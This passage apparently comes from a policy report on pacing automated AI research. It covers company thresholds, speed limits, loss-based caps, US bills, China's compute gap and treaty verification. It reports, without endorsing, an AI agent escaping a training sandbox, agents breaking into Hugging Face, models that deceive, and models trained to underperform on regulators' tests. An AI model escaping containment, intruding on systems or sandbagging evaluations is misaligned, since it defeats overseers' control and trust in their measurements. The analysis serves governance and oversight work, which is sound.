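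OpenAI's April 2025 framework also has two levels. A model reaches the lower level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as an excellent mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. A model reaches the upper level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

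Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of its lower threshold. By September 2025, the company had dropped the number and referred only to AI progress accelerating substantially from historical rates. The company's higher threshold is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Both thresholds call for stronger protection of the model's weights and a safety case before large-scale internal use.

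The 17-month example gives a rough idea of how early the numerical thresholds would work. The calculation below treats the example's starting pace as the baseline for all three and assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three:

| Threshold | When the company reaches it | Time left before the tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the baseline pace (Anthropic, 2026) | Month 9.5 | About 7.5 months |
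| Three times (Google DeepMind's 2024 example) | Month 12.5 | About 4.5 months |
| Five times, sustained for three months (OpenAI, 2025) | Month 18 | None |

OpenAI would therefore confirm its speed threshold about a month after progress had passed ten times its starting pace. Its other test, a superhuman research scientist, might give earlier warning, but only if the company recognised one. Anthropic's threshold leaves much more time, though reporting delays and a slow decision could use up most of it.

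Insiders make the decision at all three companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. At OpenAI, the leadership decides after advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee can overrule the leadership. Google DeepMind uses internal councils. OpenAI's framework also allows the company, under some conditions, to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is when the temptation to race would be greatest.

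California's SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the change within 30 days, so a company about to cross a threshold could legally raise it first. Some changes are improvements. Anthropic addressed METR's main objection to its February report by replacing a threshold based on full automation with one based on the speed of progress. But Anthropic made that change after its staff had begun to disagree about whether a model was near the old threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient. A regulator could solve this by keeping the old threshold in force until someone outside the company approves the new one.

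### Four kinds of limit

Chan and colleagues' first option is to set conditions for continuing. A company could expand automated research only if it had, for example, robust monitoring of the AI systems doing the work. A company with better safeguards could therefore move faster. The main weakness is that someone has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and much of the evidence would come from a company that wants to continue.

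A cap on growth limits how much capabilities can increase in a given period, whatever the safeguards. It would directly prevent years of progress from happening in months. However, companies measure a model's capabilities after training it, so a company would already have any model that turned out to be above the cap. The regulator would then have to make the company lock the model away or wait until the cap had risen enough. A company might also train its model to do badly on the regulator's tests. Secret tests and inspectors would help, but a cap still depends more than any other limit on measuring capabilities correctly.

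Officials could also pause particular workloads, such as large experiments that AI systems design and run without people. Chan and colleagues suggest monitoring high-stakes experiments and building the option to shut them down. Pausing a workload is much less disruptive than stopping a whole company, but the company can move the work elsewhere. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, for example, work on other models made up for most of the lost experiments. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for allowing that, but if the restriction had been meant to slow research down, it would have mostly failed.

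The AI 2040 plan goes furthest, with an agreed schedule of capabilities. Every company would know in advance what it may build and when, which leaves less room for sudden decisions under pressure. But whoever sets the schedule has to guess years ahead which capabilities will be dangerous and how good the safeguards will be. Governments would also have to keep to it through several elections while the forbidden models became cheaper to train every year. That makes it the most fragile of the four, though it would provide the most time if governments kept to it.

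### "Pacing the Frontier"

Staff at the companies asked for the means to slow down before their employers proposed any limits. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison gives a later count of 1,324.

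In their open letter, frontier lab employees said they wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause, which probably helped them attract so many signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

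Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies needed outside help. They increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but none could risk slowing down alone.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei also gave a reason for slowing down now that hadn't applied in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little about dangerous systems. Current models do show such behaviour, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two to study it could greatly reduce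 the risk.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and about to go public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Even if the leading company is sincere, it benefits from a limit that preserves its lead. This is a good reason to give the decision to someone else, but it doesn't show that the limit is wrong.

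### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a common measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reads a passage one word at a time and always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better for both. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts and some reasoning, so perplexity partly reflects general ability.

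Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They said only that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company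 that broke the rules.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that moves only when safeguards improve could still hold a company back for a long time. But as it stands, the proposal would let each company decide that its own safeguards were sufficient, and a company that did so would hardly be limited.

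Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss measures a model after pretraining and misses what it then learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137, while o3 scores 149 with a loss of 0.902. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. It also reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from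 130 to 140.

Second, a company can alter the measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A company close to the limit would want a higher loss, and could get it without making the model less useful, for example by testing it on text unlike its training data. Finally, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

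Kaplan's examples are convincing evidence that loss shouldn't be the only measure, but they are a weaker objection to Pachocki's proposal, which allowed for other measurements. Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures would make the system harder to game, but would give companies more to argue about when the measures disagreed.

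A more basic obstacle to a common limit is that each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can at present compare how fast the figures fall but not their levels. A regulator could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and reporting the loss per byte, since models divide text into tokens differently. Loss would be one of the easier measurements to standardise, and would then be a useful cross-check on the others.

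### A waiting period between generations

Amodei (2026) proposed a different kind of speed limit on the same day as Altman and Brockman. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with five elements, including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent full RSI. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a small version of this speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

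In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this 14-day wait almost absurdly short and imagines RSI running for six more generations of Claude. Six such waits would delay the last generation by 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' account in Parekh's *AI* (2026). Six waits of that length would delay the last generation by about a year to a year and a half.

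A fixed wait has the advantage of slowing a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one. A 14-day wait adds about 8% to a six-month generation but doubles a two-week one. A fixed wait also sets a minimum generation time, which on Ord's analysis rules out growth that reaches infinity in finite time. But the minimum has to be long enough to matter. If training took no time, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow only about four.

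The wait doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, and research can continue with the previous model in the meantime. A company might also make many small improvements to one model and claim that none of them advanced the frontier. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, though, because an evaluator inside the company could look up which model had worked on which experiment without measuring any model's capabilities.

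### Powers in the American bills

According to Transformer's December comparison, the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all let the federal government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have to decide largely case by case what was too dangerous. The MONITOR Act requires approval only at release. The SAFE AI Act fits the problem best because it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but its main weakness is its long start-up period.

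Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would give officials much less power. They could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That requirement would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would work poorly against an intelligence explosion, because research could be going three times as fast as before without any single model posing an imminent risk. By the time one did, the acceleration might be nearly over. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei was asking Congress for a speed limit, which would need a different legal test.

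California's SB 27 would instead limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capabilities. But if automated researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing better experiments, software progress could still accelerate under the cap.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving companies a financial reason to be careful. Amodei wants any new rules to leave existing liability in place but doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it isn't enough, because it doesn't align companies' incentives with safety. One reason is that the worst outcomes of an intelligence explosion would cause far more damage than any company could pay for, and there might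 be no working court to make it pay.

### Antitrust, favouritism and the cost of delay

Companies that agree to slow down could be breaking competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Less than a week later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers considered the company leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors.

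Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit may fail, since supporting a policy in public isn't the same as making a secret deal, but it could still discourage companies from discussing limits. Disclosure also carries a legal risk, because a court might see evidence of collusion if rivals regularly exchanged current figures on their research. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. Companies could also send their figures to a regulator, who would decide what to pass on.

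The government could also misuse this power. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed mechanisms could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Officials could do this without openly breaking any rule, by inspecting one company more strictly or approving another's safeguards faster. Applying the same numerical triggers to every company would leave less room for favouritism than a general power to block dangerous models, and publishing each decision with its reasons would make unequal treatment easier to spot. Companies should also be able to appeal to a court. The order should normally stay in force during the appeal, because suspending it for a few months could defeat the purpose of a pause.

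Limiting AI progress could also delay medical cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths. The length of the delay depends on how strict the limit is. A cap at twice the 2024 pace would still allow ten years of progress in five, so it would delay cures only compared with an intelligence explosion, which might not happen. A complete stop would do far more harm and would need a much stronger justification.

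### Whether disclosure has slowed any company

No published figure on research speed has clearly made a company slow down. The nearest examples came after accidents. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep the agent from affecting anything outside. The company says it did this "at a real competitive cost". But its own staff knew about the escape, so OpenAI didn't need a disclosure rule to learn of the danger.

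Anthropic's case is more promising. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

In September, Amodei had given two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, which Anthropic could see in its own records, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Outsiders knew the details of the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it and METR and Redwood Research investigated it. So one company's disclosure, which no law required, probably contributed to a delay at another.

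Anthropic's delay is much weaker evidence that disclosure alone would work. The company already had its own evidence of acceleration, and Congress was considering rules that might force it to slow down. In September, it began publishing *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Anthropic said it would expect these measurements to change if companies coordinated on pacing, but it didn't name a level at which it would slow down unilaterally. It chose the length of its delay and can end it at any time.

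## Extending the regime to rival countries and hidden projects

Governments, like companies, have reason to hesitate before slowing down alone. If only the United States limited automated research, the self-improvement loop could continue in China, in an American company's foreign offices or in an undeclared data centre. The American lead in compute would probably allow a US-only regime to work for some time. But China's best public models are only months behind, and most of the technology for verifying a treaty doesn't exist yet.

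### When a rival could overtake

A calculation shows when a limit in the leading country would let another country overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by L months of progress at its current pace. A limit cuts that pace to a fraction s, while the rival advances at a fraction p of the leader's old pace. If p is larger than s, the rival catches up after L / (p − s) months, and otherwise it never does.

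| Leader's pace under the limit | Rival's pace | Catches up from 3 months behind | Catches up from 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 3 months | 1 year |
| Half | Full | 6 months | 2 years |
| Half | 60% | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| Half | Half or less | Never | Never |

With the three-month lag of December 2026, the United States could lose its lead by spring if it stopped research completely. A limit meant only to prevent an intelligence explosion could be much looser. If the limit allowed research at twice today's pace, a rival could catch up only by going even faster, which would probably require an acceleration of its own.

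The calculation may also overestimate the rival, because a company that keeps up by copying might slow down once it had nobody to copy.

Companies could also move their research abroad. They can't easily move a data centre with a million chips, but they can rent chips in another country and use them from their existing offices. A law that applies only to work done within the jurisdiction, as New York's does, encourages this. A better law would cover all large data centres in the country, whoever uses them, and all companies based there, wherever they run their experiments.

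### How far behind China is in compute

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, their study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fans suggested that buildings were running.

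They combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, updated two weeks later, puts the site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

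This comparison covers single sites, not countries or companies. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and four companies, including Anthropic, share Colossus 2. But chip production shows a similar gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling probably wouldn't close the gap soon. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

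Having less compute would slow a software-driven intelligence explosion in China but might not prevent one. Under the estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers, a rival with a fourteenth of its compute could still run about 1.4 million. In the standard growth equation, a smaller workforce makes every stage take longer but doesn't change whether r is above 1. If progress were proportional to compute, a 14-fold gap would lengthen the 17-month example to about 20 years. If progress rose only with the square root of compute, it would take about five years.

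Both figures would give an American regime plenty of time, but they rest on the assumption that China starts from the same software and gets no help from American methods. The short lag between Chinese and American models is a reason to doubt the figures, since it could mean that copying is easy or that a shortage of chips matters less than the equation implies.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies have also remotely used Nvidia chips located in other countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026), the export control agency in the US Commerce Department, says the rule should stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits on shipping chips to China.

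According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, which is less than 1% of Horinger's capacity. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

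If the rule works, it will widen the compute gap and give the United States more time to act alone. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. But the rule depends on what suppliers know about their customers, and a Chinese company could use a foreign one to hide its identity.

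The rule is also a useful model for a transparency law because it covers who uses the chips as well as where they are. But it may backfire as a way to learn about Chinese research, because a company that can no longer rent chips from a foreign provider will do more of its work in China, where American officials can see less of it.

### How one country could check another's research

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper on verification starts with what a government would need to know about the other side, namely where its AI chips are, how it uses them and what the resulting models can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, turn this into four claims for an inspector to check:

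- The country used its declared chips in the way it reported.
- Those uses followed the agreed rules.
- It didn't also use the declared chips for something large that it left out.
- It has no large hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips that add up to one.

A country that wants to cheat only has to get past the weakest check, so perfect records from every declared data centre would be of little use if it could build another one in secret.

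Checks at a declared site might begin with the country reporting its chips and what they are doing. Inspectors would compare a random sample of the chips with records that track each one from the factory to its destruction. The company would then hand over its training code, data and saved copies of the model from different points in a training run. A separate group of computers, guarded by both sides, would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether the results match. Inspectors would use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. They would also interview staff, who would have a protected way to report violations.

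The company's secrets could stay fairly safe because the guarded computers could take in a large amount of information but send out only a short answer, such as whether the model passed a test. The inspecting side would supply the computers, and the inspected side would control everything that left the room.

Only some of these methods are ready:

| Method | What it could reveal | State of development |
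|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and site inspections | The location and rough size of large data centres | Usable now, but can miss underground or scattered sites |
| Chip accounting | Who holds the chips and whether any are missing | Uses fairly simple methods, but older chips are hard to trace |
| Records made by the chips themselves | Which code and data they ran | Needs much more secure chips |
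| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs new devices and, for the strongest version, redesigned hardware |
| Power sensors and repeated stretches of training | Undeclared work or false reports | Needs research and leaves a margin of error |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any violation that enough people know about | Usable now, but people may stay loyal or be afraid |
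| National intelligence | Any violation | In use now, even without the other side's consent |

The chips' own records would be the most precise, but today's chips aren't secure enough to rely on. Researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD products in 2024. If a flaw were in the hardware, the only remedy might be to replace the chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for four million H100s. External devices avoid part of this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them for security alone, but someone would have to make and install up to millions of them.

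So for now, a treaty would rely mostly on people to disclose violations. Hundreds of people usually know about a frontier model, and a government would find it difficult to keep them all quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But automated research needs fewer people, so the methods that are ready now would become less reliable as AI took over the research. Baker and colleagues point out that managers and data centre staff would probably remain. They also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could train that behaviour away, though the people who did so might disclose it.

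Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) tools for lessons AI inspectors could use. The IAEA has cameras, inspectors and decades of practice, yet it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably need help from those agencies too.

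*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) analyses ways to verify several possible agreements. According to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, it makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics to make its conclusions more robust. That is sensible, because governments most need verification when they trust each other least. An article in Lawfare concludes that AI verification between states is possible but "not trivial". This seems right for large training runs, but it is too optimistic for research into better algorithms.

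### Why software progress is easier to hide

A researcher could remember an algorithmic insight and carry it to a secret project, where small experiments might be enough to develop it. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work on the scale of a large training run, which uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They don't claim to catch anything much smaller, and checking smaller computers would be far more intrusive.

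Better algorithms also reduce the size of project that a country has to hide. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in three months. Training a model at the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws would therefore take about 32,000 of them, or two-fifths of Horinger's capacity. Each doubling of training efficiency halves that number:

| Point in the 17-month example | H100s needed to train the same model in three months |
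|---|---|
| Start | 32,000 |
| Month 12.5, after four doublings | 2,000 |
| Month 17, after nine doublings | About 60 |

At Horinger's level of efficiency, 2,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 5 megawatts, which would be easy to hide in an ordinary data centre, and 60 H100-equivalents would fit in one room.

These figures assume that the hidden project has all the latest methods, although only some of them would leak. The calculation also holds the model's ability fixed while the public frontier advances. But a hidden project may not need to match the frontier if an older model is already good enough to automate research. With a thousandth of OpenAI's compute, the project could run the equivalent of about 20,000 researchers, more than any frontier company employs.

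A country could hide a project at a declared site instead of building a secret one. Suppose power sensors could account for all but 2% of the activity at a declared site with a million H100-equivalents. The country could then use 20,000 of them for unapproved research. The largest declared data centres might therefore be the best places to hide a small project, especially if its experiments resembled approved work.

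Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't prevent violations indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use it to monitor the frontier, so that governments can prepare defences before new capabilities spread. Governments could gain more time by also limiting chip production and perhaps experiments that use a lot of compute. Gaining time to prepare is a realistic aim for a treaty. It could slow a secret intelligence explosion and make one riskier to attempt, but only while useful projects remained large enough to find.

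### A treaty, a domestic regime or a threat

Under a treaty like AI 2040's, American and Chinese auditors would work in each other's data centres, so the two countries wouldn't need to trust each other. The AI Futures Project adds that publishing the logs would help catch cheats, who couldn't predict what analyses the public would run and would probably find it easier to deceive a small team of overworked auditors.

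This is the only one of the three options that could slow both countries without giving either an advantage, but it also requires the most from them. Each would have to admit a rival's inspectors to some of its most valuable sites, and the inspectors would need equipment that engineers haven't yet built or tested. Other countries with many chips would have to join too. Public logs would also spread new methods to the small hidden projects that inspectors are least likely to find.

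A country could instead start by applying the regime to its own companies, which would show it how fast research was accelerating and which inspection methods worked. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many methods for verifying a treaty would also work within one country. They add that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strict chip controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved the American lead.

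A three-month lead leaves little room for restraint, which is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause but not against reporting, since confidential reports to a regulator hardly slow a company down. A mild limit would also be safe for as long as the rival couldn't exceed it. Security for model weights may be the weaker part of the plan, because a stolen model would save the thief the cost of training it.

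The third option is deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that other states have good reason to stop any country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, because that country could dominate them if it succeeds and would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. Rivals could respond with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

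Deterrence needs no treaty, and large data centres are hard to hide and fairly easy to damage. But a state has to know when to act, and a software-driven intelligence explosion could happen in buildings that look the same as they did a year earlier. Even from inside Anthropic, METR couldn't measure the company's speed-up precisely. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less, and a false alarm might lead to an attack. An attack could start a war between nuclear powers, and destroying the chips wouldn't destroy the methods. A small hidden project might escape altogether.

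The threat of sabotage also gives countries a reason to scatter and hide their data centres, which would make verification harder. Baker and colleagues consider the risk that declarations could become lists of targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union still told each other where their nuclear bases were. Fear of attack could even persuade a country to accept inspections, since proving that it wasn't attempting an intelligence explosion would be safer than leaving rivals to guess. Chan and colleagues want governments to clarify whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research, and to run war games. That would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but deterrence still seems much better as a reason to negotiate an agreement than as a substitute for one.

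The best approach for now is probably to require reports at home, impose only limits that the compute gap can support, and pay for verification research immediately. Governments can't rush that research once an explosion has begun, because testing verification devices against people trying to defeat them takes time.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments haven't announced any limit on automated research or any right to inspect each other's data centres.

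Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

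Keeping weapons under human control does not limit the pace of AI research, so a country could do it throughout an intelligence explosion. The incident channel is more relevant. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing incidents to build confidence and setting norms for reporting early-warning indicators. The two governments could use the channel for both, for example by telling each other when an AI agent escapes from a test or when a company's research passes an agreed speed.

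Rival countries would have little reason to believe each other's figures without a way to check them. They could start small with a joint trial at one declared data centre in each country. Engineers from both sides could install power sensors, repeat parts of a harmless training run and try to hide undeclared work from each other.
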